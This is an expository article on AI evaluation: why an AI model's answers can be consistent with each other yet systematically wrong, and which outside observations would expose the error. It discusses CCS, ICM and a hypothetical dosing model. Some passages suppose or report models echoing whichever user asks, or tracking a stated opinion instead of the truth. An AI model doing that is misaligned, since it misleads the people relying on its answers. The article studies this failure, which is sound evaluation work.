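# AI Systems That Are Consistent but Systematically Wrong: Worked Cases and What Would Expose Them

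## What consistency probes test and what a pass shows

A consistency probe compares an AI model's answers, or its internal states, with one another rather than with the world. The simplest probe asks a model the same question twice. If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the subject. Researchers use these probes when nobody can check a model's answers one by one. However, answers can agree with each other and all be false. How much this matters depends on the kind of errors the model makes.

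Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A computer may take a long time to find the factors of a large number, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them. Other answers are about as hard to check as to produce. No one can check a forecast for 2040 until then. When a chess engine that beats every human player rates a single position, no human can say whether the rating is right, although anyone can see who wins the game. A judge who refuses bail removes the evidence that would have tested the decision, because a suspect in jail has little chance to reoffend.

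Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. They call it the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way around it called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes, rather than what the correct output is. One such relation can be used to check millions of test cases without any correct labels.

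### The P and Q scheme

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this approach to AI models whose answers people cannot judge. Let f be the model, x₁, …, xₙ some inputs, and y₁, …, yₙ the true answers, which exist although nobody knows them. The tester picks a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, both of which a person can verify, such that for the true answers

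P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if its own answers obey the same rule for all inputs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Their example is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the cup, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. Here P is "the first event entails the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". Suppose the model gives Argentina only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Correct answers would satisfy Q, and these violate it, so at least one is wrong. The violation doesn't show whether the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both.

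Passing does not show that the answers are true, because many false answers also satisfy Q. A forecaster who says 90% for the cup and 95% for the group stage passes, and so does one who says 2% and 3%. Argentina won all three group matches and then lost the final 1–0 to Spain (PBS News, *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0*, 2026). Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The average of these scores is the Brier score, and lower is better. The first forecaster's 90% for the cup scores 0.81, and the second's 3% for the group stage scores 0.94, so both did badly. One tournament is weak evidence about the accuracy of anyone's probabilities, but comparing a forecaster's two numbers with each other could not have provided evidence of this kind.

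A violation proves an error only if the implication being tested holds, and it may not hold if a "paraphrase" describes a slightly different event. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand but acknowledged that some unsound ones might remain. Randomness is a smaller concern. When they asked the model identical questions four times, they found that chance variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements between paraphrases.

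### The probes in use

The table lists the probes that matter for the cases below. In the last row, an internal state is the set of numbers a network computes while it processes a text.

| Probe | What the tester does | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the same question several times | The answers mean the same |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question | The answer stays the same |
| Negation | Asks about A and about not-A | p(A) + p(not-A) = 1 |
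| Entailment | Asks about A and about B, where A entails B | p(A) ≤ p(B) |
| Probability sums | Asks for p(A) directly, then case by case | p(A) = p(B)·p(A given B) + p(not-B)·p(A given not-B) |
| Cross-examination | Asks follow-up questions over several turns | No later answer contradicts the first claim |
| Comparison across users and framings | Changes who asks, or the setting of the question | The answer to a factual question stays the same |
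| Internal states | Reads the network's states for related statements | The readings fit together as truths and falsehoods would |

Repetition is the easiest of these probes to run and the easiest to pass while wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen extra answers to each question and separated out the errors that had the same meaning every time. They then tested a detector that measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. On errors that varied between samples, it ranked wrong answers as more suspect than right ones 82% to 92% of the time. On errors that never varied, it did so only 36% to 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is expected, because an error selected for perfect agreement looks safer to such a detector than the average correct answer. Across Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, the varying errors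 became rarer with size, while the constant ones held steady or became slightly more common. Those models are small by current standards, so the trend may not extend to today's largest.

Some versions of the negation check penalise a model only when p(A) and p(not-A) add up to more than 1. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) shows that a model can pass these versions by affirming very little. For example, 10% for a statement and 10% for its opposite counts as no violation. Requiring the sum to equal 1 rules this out, but a model can still pass by answering 50% to everything. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) sets out ten checks and notes that a forecaster that does this passes several of them. It passes seven, but fails the two that multiply conditional probabilities, because 50% of 50% is 25%, and the one that splits "P or Q" into two exclusive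 parts, because the parts add up to 100%, not 50%. A varied set of checks is therefore much harder to satisfy by accident than any single check.

Checking whether probabilities add up is a harder test when the cases concern a latent variable, a fact that the person asking cannot observe directly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short sets of records, such as the track records of several news sources. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of a claim, the probability that a given source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful or careless. The models' probabilities over the possible cases almost always added up to 1. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from their own case-by-case sums by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash knew the true probabilities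 and could measure accuracy separately. Even when a model's direct answer nearly matched its case-by-case sum, its average error was equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near one half, depending on the model. Part of that gap reflects how a model turns words like "usually" into numbers, which is as much a matter of interpretation as error.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tests claims by cross-examination, in which one language model questions another, or a second copy of the same one, about a claim it has made. One model had named Hera as the Greek god of marriage but, under questioning, gave Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as the goddess, so the examiner rejected the original claim. With the models of 2023, the method caught over 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. It works when the model can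 also give true answers that conflict with the false claim. If the model had also lacked the fact about Hymenaeus, the questions would not have exposed a contradiction.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tests consistency across framings by placing an irrelevant sentence before each question and measuring how much the answers change. For instance, a remark about tourists at an ancient castle preceded an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. On arithmetic word problems, stability across these framings ranked right answers above wrong ones 92% of the time, compared with 86% for stability when the question was repeated unchanged. On high-school statistics questions, the figures were 60% and 58%, not far above guessing.

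A pass carries some information even though it proves nothing. Potash found that in every model, answers with large inconsistencies had two to five times the error of coherent ones. Across a range of forecasters, Paleka and colleagues found that violations of one check on conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets. Some of that correlation arises because better models do better at both. On questions drawn from news articles, violations of the negation check correlated at −0.36 with the Brier score, so the more consistent forecasters were if anything less accurate there. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its own answers until they fitted together, it became more consistent on the checks it was adjusting for but not reliably more accurate. Consistency looks like a decent sign of accuracy in models that nobody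 has tuned for consistency, but tuning for it is a poor way to improve accuracy.

### Three statements and two opposite sets of answers

For example, a pump pushes water through a buried pipe with a valve that is either open or shut. The engineers know that pressure above the valve is high exactly when the valve is shut. They ask a model about three statements.

| Statement | Answers, set 1 | Answers, set 2 |
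|---|---|---|
| The valve is open | True | False |
| The valve is shut | False | True |
| The pressure above the valve is high | False | True |

Three statements allow eight combinations of true and false. The constraints rule out six of them and leave two, which disagree on every statement. Using probabilities does not help, because a model that gives probability p to the valve being open and 1 − p to each of the other statements satisfies every sum and every entailment, whatever p is. Adding a fourth question does not help either. Suppose we also ask whether water reaches the far end of the pipe, which happens exactly when the valve is open. There are now sixteen combinations, but the same two survive, each with one more answer. Checking the pressure gauge would show which of the two is correct.

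Philosophers have long raised this point against coherence theories of justification, which hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls it the alternative systems objection, that for any coherent system of beliefs there may be equally coherent systems that contradict it. The entry also describes an isolation objection, that it is unclear how fit among beliefs could be a guide to reality when experience has no essential part in the theory. Most real subjects have constraints less symmetrical than the valve's, so a large body of false answers might not stay coherent in practice even if logic permits it.

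### Within one context and across contexts

Suppose two engineers use the same model. Ana mentions that she believes the valve is open, Ben mentions that he believes it is shut, and the model agrees with each of them. Either engineer can repeat, reword or negate the question, or cross-examine the model, and its answers will stay consistent with that engineer's belief. They will see the contradiction only when they compare answers.

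Ana and Ben each ran a within-context probe, a consistency probe that keeps the user, framing and conversation fixed. When they compared notes, they ran a cross-context probe, which compares answers given to different users or under different framings. Testers normally run repetition, paraphrase, negation, entailment, probability-sum and cross-examination probes within one context, though they could run any of them across several. Readings of internal states can be within-context or cross-context.

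What a pass shows depends on this distinction. If all the probes were within-context, a pass is compatible with a model that has no settled answer about the valve and takes its answer from whoever is asking. If the tester also compared contexts, a pass rules out that behavior, but only for the contexts the tester varied. Wu and colleagues required their added sentences to be neutral, neither supporting nor contradicting any answer. That suits their purpose, but a model that always agrees with the user's stated opinion could still get a perfect score. A model that gives Ana, Ben and everybody else the same wrong answer, that the valve is open when it is shut, passes both kinds of probe.

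### Systematic error and outside observation

The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard dictionary of measurement terms, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a ...". Averaging many measurements reduces random error, which varies unpredictably, but not systematic error.

Bathroom scales show why some systematic errors are easier to find than others. A scale that adds two kilograms to every reading gives the same result each time, so repeating a measurement doesn't expose the error. Weighing two bags separately and then together does, because the separate readings add up to two kilograms more than the joint one. A scale that reads 5% heavy passes even this second test, because 1.05a + 1.05b = 1.05(a + b). The proportional error preserves the relation being tested, so finding it requires a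 reference weight.

A systematic error in an AI model comes from a stable rule, so it recurs predictably. The rule might be "treat this valve as open" or "agree with the engineer who asks." The second rule gives different answers to different engineers, but anyone who knows what an engineer believes can predict the answer that engineer will get.

The reference weight and the pressure gauge provide outside observations, meaning evidence whose result depends on something besides the model's own answers and logic, such as a measurement or a later event. A test counts as an outside observation if its result could have been different even with the model's answers, and any internal states the test reads, unchanged. The final was an outside observation because if Torres had missed and Argentina had gone on to win, every forecast made before the tournament would have been the same, but its score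 would have changed. The comparison between 50% and 40% was not an outside observation, because those two numbers fully determine its result.

By this standard, much of what passes for checking relies only on the model. Asking the model whether it is sure, or asking for its reasons or a citation, just produces another answer, whereas opening the cited document and reading it is an outside check. An expert adds an outside observation by inspecting the valve, but adds very little by reading only the model's explanation and finding it persuasive. A detector that reads internal states is a consistency probe if it looks only for readings that fit together. If its makers trained it on answers already marked right or wrong, those marks supply outside information. Even that helps only so much. The detectors that Tan and colleagues trained this way did better on constant errors than the measure of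 scatter did, but clearly worse on constant errors than on varying ones.

A second model is an intermediate case. It counts as outside because its answer can differ while the first model's answers stay fixed. Tan and colleagues found this useful. A larger Llama model made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model repeated an error every time. But two models that learned from the same mistaken texts can share a mistake, and then their agreement is weak evidence about the valve.

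## Methods that search a model for its most consistent answers

A consistency probe tests answers that a model has already given, but several research groups have used consistency to choose the answers. They search through many possible sets of answers, or many ways of reading a model's internal states, and keep whichever is most consistent. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation, which means getting answers from a model without correct labels. It would be very useful if it worked, because a model may have learned things that its ordinary answers don't reflect and that no human could check. But the buried valve case had two coherent sets of answers, so a search for coherence needs something besides coherence to pick the right one.

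### Contrast-Consistent Search

A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat human mistakes even if its internal states separate true statements from false ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed reading those states instead of the output. The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. The researcher answers each question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and doesn't need to know which one is true. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its internal state for each.

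The two states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher averages the states of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. The researcher hopes that, after this normalisation, the main difference left within a pair is that one text is true and the other false.

The researcher then trains a small classifier that turns a normalised state φ into a probability that the text is true:

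p = σ(θ·φ + b).

Here θ holds a weight for each number in the state, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is the same negation check as before. Answering 50% to everything still passes this check, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which penalizes such answers.

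| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A classifier that assigns 90% probability to cats being mammals has the same loss as one that assigns 90% to their not being mammals. Training can find a direction in the model's states, but someone still has to decide which end means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever option gave higher accuracy on the test questions. This uses the correct answers, but only to make one either-or choice per test set. They noted that conjunctions could in principle settle the choice without labels, because a true statement joined by "and" to a false one makes a false statement, and a classifier with its ends swapped would label it true. This test can't show that the direction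 represents truth, because one person's mistaken beliefs can follow the rule for "and" just as well as true ones.

Averaged over five language models of the time and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS still scored 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, and a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect as a prefix of wrong ones. UnifiedQA may simply have performed badly on an unusual prompt.

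Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their consistency conditions, but one of their own results raises a doubt about how much those conditions contributed. A method that uses the direction along which the paired states differ most (the top principal component), without the consistency loss, reached 70.1% accuracy.

### Any yes-or-no feature has a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Their Theorem 1 takes any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then the consistency loss is

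[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

and the confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is 0. The total is the lowest possible, and the resulting classifier answers "yes" exactly where h is 1.

The rule h could be "the question contains the letter k" or "an astrologer would say yes". Twenty questions allow 2²⁰ such rules, more than a million, and all of them score perfectly. The valve's constraints ruled out six of the eight combinations, but the CCS loss rules out none because it compares each answer only with its own negation, not with the answers to other questions.

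Theorem 2 covers real classifiers, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any classifier and any choice of questions, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts in each chosen pair leaves the total loss unchanged, provided a small correction is made so that the confidence loss is symmetrical. This is the swap from the top two rows of the table, applied one question at a time.

Both theorems show that such classifiers exist, but not that training would find them. CCS can only weight and add the numbers in a state, so it cannot represent most rules once there are far more questions than numbers in the state. What it finds depends on which features are salient, meaning prominent in the model's internal states, whether or not they relate to truth. CCS may work well if truth is the most salient feature, but the theorems refute the argument that it must find truth.

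### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice, along with two simpler methods that group the paired states without a consistency loss. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and two 11-billion-parameter T5 models, one tuned to follow instructions. These models are now very old, so the details of the 2023 results may not carry over to current models.

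In one experiment, where the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, all the methods had classified the unaltered reviews well, but their accuracy on the altered prompts fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word. CCS gave different results from different random starting points, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant, and when the task was to identify a text's topic, the simpler methods mostly still found the right answer.

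Real data doesn't end in "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added that she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With the instruction-tuned model, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar effect. They also noted that the classifier may only have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the text. That possibility weakens the evidence that Chinchilla represented what Alice believed, though the methods missed the sentiment either way.

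The version with an implicit opinion comes closest to a systematic error. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism and avoided saying "company". The researchers then gave the model a new text on which Alice had stated no view. With Chinchilla, nearly half the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on every other topic. The simpler methods and the instruction-tuned model stayed accurate. In the runs that failed, the classifier followed a stable rule that was wrong about one topic, and the consistency loss did not reveal the error.

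Farquhar and colleagues expected that adding more consistency conditions would deal with "Banana" but not with Alice. A capable model is likely to represent what people believe, since this helps it predict what they will write, and the beliefs of a reasonably coherent person or fictional character will satisfy the extra conditions too.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to meet this difficulty by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of statements true or false and scores the set D as

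U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how predictable the labels are from one another. For each statement, a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) is given all the other statements with their labels and assigns a probability to that statement's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and the constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

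Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The two statements about lying must get opposite labels, and so must the two about code, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets follow a simple rule, either "the honest option is more harmless" or its opposite. CCS would score those two sets equally. ICM scores the honest one higher, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing assigns the honest rule a higher probability.

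The score depends mostly on predictability. With natural logarithms and α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from, a set of four labels scores about −21 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, and about −139 if it gives each 0.5. A single contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, since the formula counts it once in each order. Contradictions would therefore persist if the search did not have a separate step for removing them.

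Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM improves one set gradually. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, repairs any contradictions this creates, and calculates the change in score, Δ. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and with probability exp(Δ/T) if the score falls. T shrinks as the search goes on, so the search can escape a bad start early on but rarely accepts a lower score later. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately. The final labels therefore seem to depend more on the probabilities the model assigns than on the initial labels.

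ICM did much better than CCS. The table gives accuracy on three tasks for Llama models trained on ICM's labels, on correct labels, or, for the last task, on labels from crowd workers.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
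| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another AI model did the scoring, so this comparison is less direct than the one in the table.

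They then designed a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always labeled that poem as better. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. "Prefer the poem with the sun" is a coherent rule that would have passed every logical check, but nothing made it more probable to the model than other coherent rules. No human could have guessed it either. The failure still shows that ICM recovers a concept already salient to the model, whatever the person asking had in mind.

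The most instructive task here was to say which of two blog posts was written by a man, given that the other was written by a woman. Five human annotators never contradicted themselves by judging post A more likely than post B to be the man's and also B more likely than A. They were right 60% of the time. ICM, held to the same logical rule, was right 80% of the time, about as good as training on correct labels. Both sets of answers were consistent by that rule, so the rule could not be used to decide which set to trust. Comparing the answers with an outside observation, the bloggers' own statements of their gender, showed that ICM's were more accurate.

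Some of ICM's success was less impressive than it first appeared. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used a model's answers from one round as examples for the next, which they call bootstrapping, and enforced logical consistency between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the accuracy that correctly labelled examples in the prompt would have added. When they reran ICM on the Alpaca task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to roughly 30,000 added about 10 percentage points when the labels were correct, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing.

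Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked answers. Its consistency rule required any two replies to the same question to share a label if both were in fact true or both false. For the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the search had to mark all four true or all four false. A model that recognised one as wrong therefore labelled the other three correctly without having to judge them. Because the rule contained this outside information, the 90.9% overstates what coherence alone achieved.

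### The 2026 stress tests

Standard benchmarks are also easier for these methods because truth is usually the most salient thing that varies in them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where something else is more salient. They tested CCS, principal components and prompting methods, with bootstrapping in place of the compute-intensive ICM.

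Canavan and colleagues first gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues take this to mean that someone's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. This fits the Alice results, but comes from a newer model and a much more ordinary sentence.

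The next test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. The labels were uncorrelated, so sorting statements by party would not separate true ones from false ones. The researchers explicitly asked the model whether each statement was factually correct. All but one of the methods still gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. This would be hard to notice from the answers alone, because political leaning divides statements about as cleanly as truth does.

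The first remedy tried was ensembling, which combines many directions in the model's states in the hope that some of them track truth. One form of it, ensembles of principal components, was the exception and avoided the political leaning. It did not solve a similar problem with online comments, where most methods picked up on toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

The other remedy is to use labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained a classifier on statements about which of two numbers is larger, where anyone can supply the right answers. They then either applied it directly to the hard task or combined it with an unsupervised method. The easy labels add outside information, and in one test they helped a lot. The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after seeing almost only safe examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, the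 classifier trained only on number comparisons ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8B model, however, the same approach reached only 67%. Comparing numbers is very different from spotting malware, and nothing guarantees that a direction learned on one task will work for the other.

A further test mixed maths problems with political value judgements, for which a good method should show low confidence. The methods showed about as much confidence on the politics as on the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. Those answers were reasonably consistent with one another. Canavan and colleagues could see all these failures because they had labels for the test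 questions. Someone using the methods on questions that humans can't answer would have no labels and might not notice the failure.

### When the most coherent answers are accurate

These methods sometimes recover nearly everything that correct labels would provide and sometimes recover a political party. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of the difference. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, taking one answer at a time:

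χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

With the minus sign removed, this is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions, so the most coherent answers are the ones that compress best. ICM resembles this scheme but does not match it exactly, because it predicts each label from all the others rather than only the earlier ones.

In their example, a model gives a 30% chance that someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. The most coherent answer is mayonnaise on both, at log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. But for burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 35%, and the same is true of ketchup for fries. Choosing mayonnaise for both gives the best chance of getting both right, but a slightly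 lower chance of getting each one right. So even when a model's probabilities are perfect, its most coherent set of answers can be slightly less accurate on individual questions.

The more important result is a bound on accuracy. Suppose N randomly chosen questions have known answers, and a search looks for the set of answers that does well on those N while staying short to describe. Let B be the number of bits the model needs to describe the true answers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

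accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees about 80% accuracy if the true answers need 100 bits, but only about 37% if they need 1,000. The guarantee depends on how coherent the true answers are under the model. Finding a highly coherent set of answers does not help if the true ones fit poorly with what the model learned.

The bound also depends on N known answers, which are outside observations. For a search without such answers, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture and an informal argument. They suggest that a pretrained model has already learned many correct answers from its training text, and that searching for coherence under that model makes use of them. They give the same argument in reply to the worry that such a search might settle on a conspiracy theory, since most conspiracy theories conflict with most of the training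 text and so score badly. They leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth uniquely. It seems least likely to be enough where the training text itself favors wrong answers, because the wrong answers then have shorter descriptions.

Qiu and colleagues report one experiment that favours coherence. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and wrong solutions designed to convince. A tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each solution on its own, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions supported each other. However, GPT-5 made up the errors on request, problem by problem, so there was little reason for them to fit together. Errors that all come from one stable rule might fit together very well.

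Pushing coherence further can also reduce accuracy. In another of their experiments, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths questions in light of one another. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, and that round usually came about halfway through. Picking the best round afterwards overstates the method's accuracy, but the gap suggests that many runs got worse after peaking. Stopping at the peak requires some way to measure accuracy, and the method was supposed to work without one.

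The same distinction matters in a related kind of training, in which a model answers each question several times, takes its most common answer as the label, and learns from that. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains why this often works even when many of the labels are wrong. Training on a question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question, so the effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the model in a common direction. Unrelated errors cancel out once the model learns from enough questions at a time, but errors that share a direction, as widely held misconceptions do, never fully cancel, however many questions are used.

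## A model with a coherent but wrong picture of one domain

The simplest coherent error comes from one wrong rule applied everywhere. Suppose a model recommends doses of a medicine, and assume for the illustration that the right dose rises with body weight to the power 0.75. An adult of 70 kg needs 100 mg, so for a patient weighing w kilograms

right dose = 100 × (w/70)^0.75 mg.

The model leaves out the exponent and scales the dose in direct proportion to weight:

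model's dose = 100 × (w/70) mg.

The model could easily learn this rule from the records of adults who mostly weighed between 60 and 80 kg. The two rules differ by less than 4% within that range and by more outside it. Patients of the same weight usually vary by much more than 4%, so training on these records would barely favor the right exponent.

| Weight | Model's dose | Right dose | Model's error |
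|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 14.3 mg | 23.2 mg | −39% |
| 20 kg | 28.6 mg | 39.1 mg | −27% |
| 40 kg | 57.1 mg | 65.7 mg | −13% |
| 60 kg | 85.7 mg | 89.1 mg | −4% |
| 70 kg | 100 mg | 100 mg | 0 |
| 80 kg | 114.3 mg | 110.5 mg | +3% |
| 140 kg | 200 mg | 168.2 mg | +19% |

### Running the probes on the dosing model

A tester who doesn't know the right rule can still run all the within-context probes. The model passes each of them.

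| Probe | What the tester asks | Why the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The dose for a 10 kg child, five times | The formula gives 14.3 mg every time |
| Paraphrase | The dose for a child of 22 pounds | 22 pounds is 10 kg, so the answer is again 14.3 mg |
| Negation | Is 20 mg more than this child needs? Is it not more? | Both answers come from comparing 20 with 14.3, so they are opposites |
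| Entailment | Is 20 mg more than the child needs? Is 25 mg? | Both exceed 14.3, so the model says yes twice |
| Probability sums | A child weighs 10 kg or 20 kg, with equal chances. Does the right dose exceed 20 mg? | The direct answer is 50%, and so is the sum of the two cases |
| Cross-examination | How many milligrams per kilogram? And for a 20 kg child? | 1.43 mg per kg, and 28.6 mg, which is 20 × 1.43 |

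The model's probability is far from the correct figure, which is 100% because both children need more than 20 mg under the right rule. Checking its numbers against each other wouldn't expose the error, because they are fully consistent. Comparing its answers across users wouldn't either, because the model applies the same formula whoever asks.

The model passes these tests because its answers would all be true in a world where the right exponent was 1, and statements that could all be true together cannot contradict each other. The same goes for a model with an exponent of 0.5 or 0.9. A contradiction can appear only if the model has another belief, perhaps about how children's bodies break down drugs, that conflicts with its dosing rule.

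A badly chosen probe could even favour the wrong model. A tester might assume that a 30 kg child needs as much as a 10 kg child and a 20 kg child together, which is true only if doses are proportional to weight, the point in dispute. The model's doses fit this assumption, since 14.3 + 28.6 = 42.9 mg. The right rule gives 23.2 + 39.1 = 62.3 mg for the two smaller children and only 53.0 mg for the larger one, so the tester would reject the right doses.

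### What blood measurements would show

Asking the model for the dose for a 10 kg child is a diagnostic question, meaning that two rival accounts of the model predict different answers to it. An answer of 14.3 mg shows that the model uses the proportional rule, while 23.2 mg would show that it uses the correct rule. A tester who doesn't know which rule is correct also needs a measurement to find out.

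Suppose doctors give patients the model's doses and measure the drug in their blood. Assume the average level is proportional to the dose divided by the speed at which the body clears the drug, and that this speed rises with weight to the power 0.75, so the right dose does too. A 10 kg child would then have 61% of the intended level, a 60 kg adult 96%, and an 80 kg adult 103%.

Blood levels also differ between patients of the same weight. If the standard deviation is 30% of the intended level, the average of n patients has a standard error of 30%/√n. The doctors would need about 250 adults of 60 kg for the shortfall to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. They would need only three children of 10 kg or about ten adults of 140 kg, because the rules differ more for very light and very heavy patients. Even the result from 250 adults might not be conclusive, because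 a blood test that read 4% low would produce the same result.

Like the children's measurements, the adult measurements are outside observations, but they are nearly useless for telling the two rules apart because both predict almost the same result for adults.

### Vintage models

Some real models have a restricted range of experience by design. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. Unlike a modern model told to imitate the past, it should have no knowledge of later events to suppress. (Researchers can also create a narrower error on purpose, by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that repeat one false claim.)

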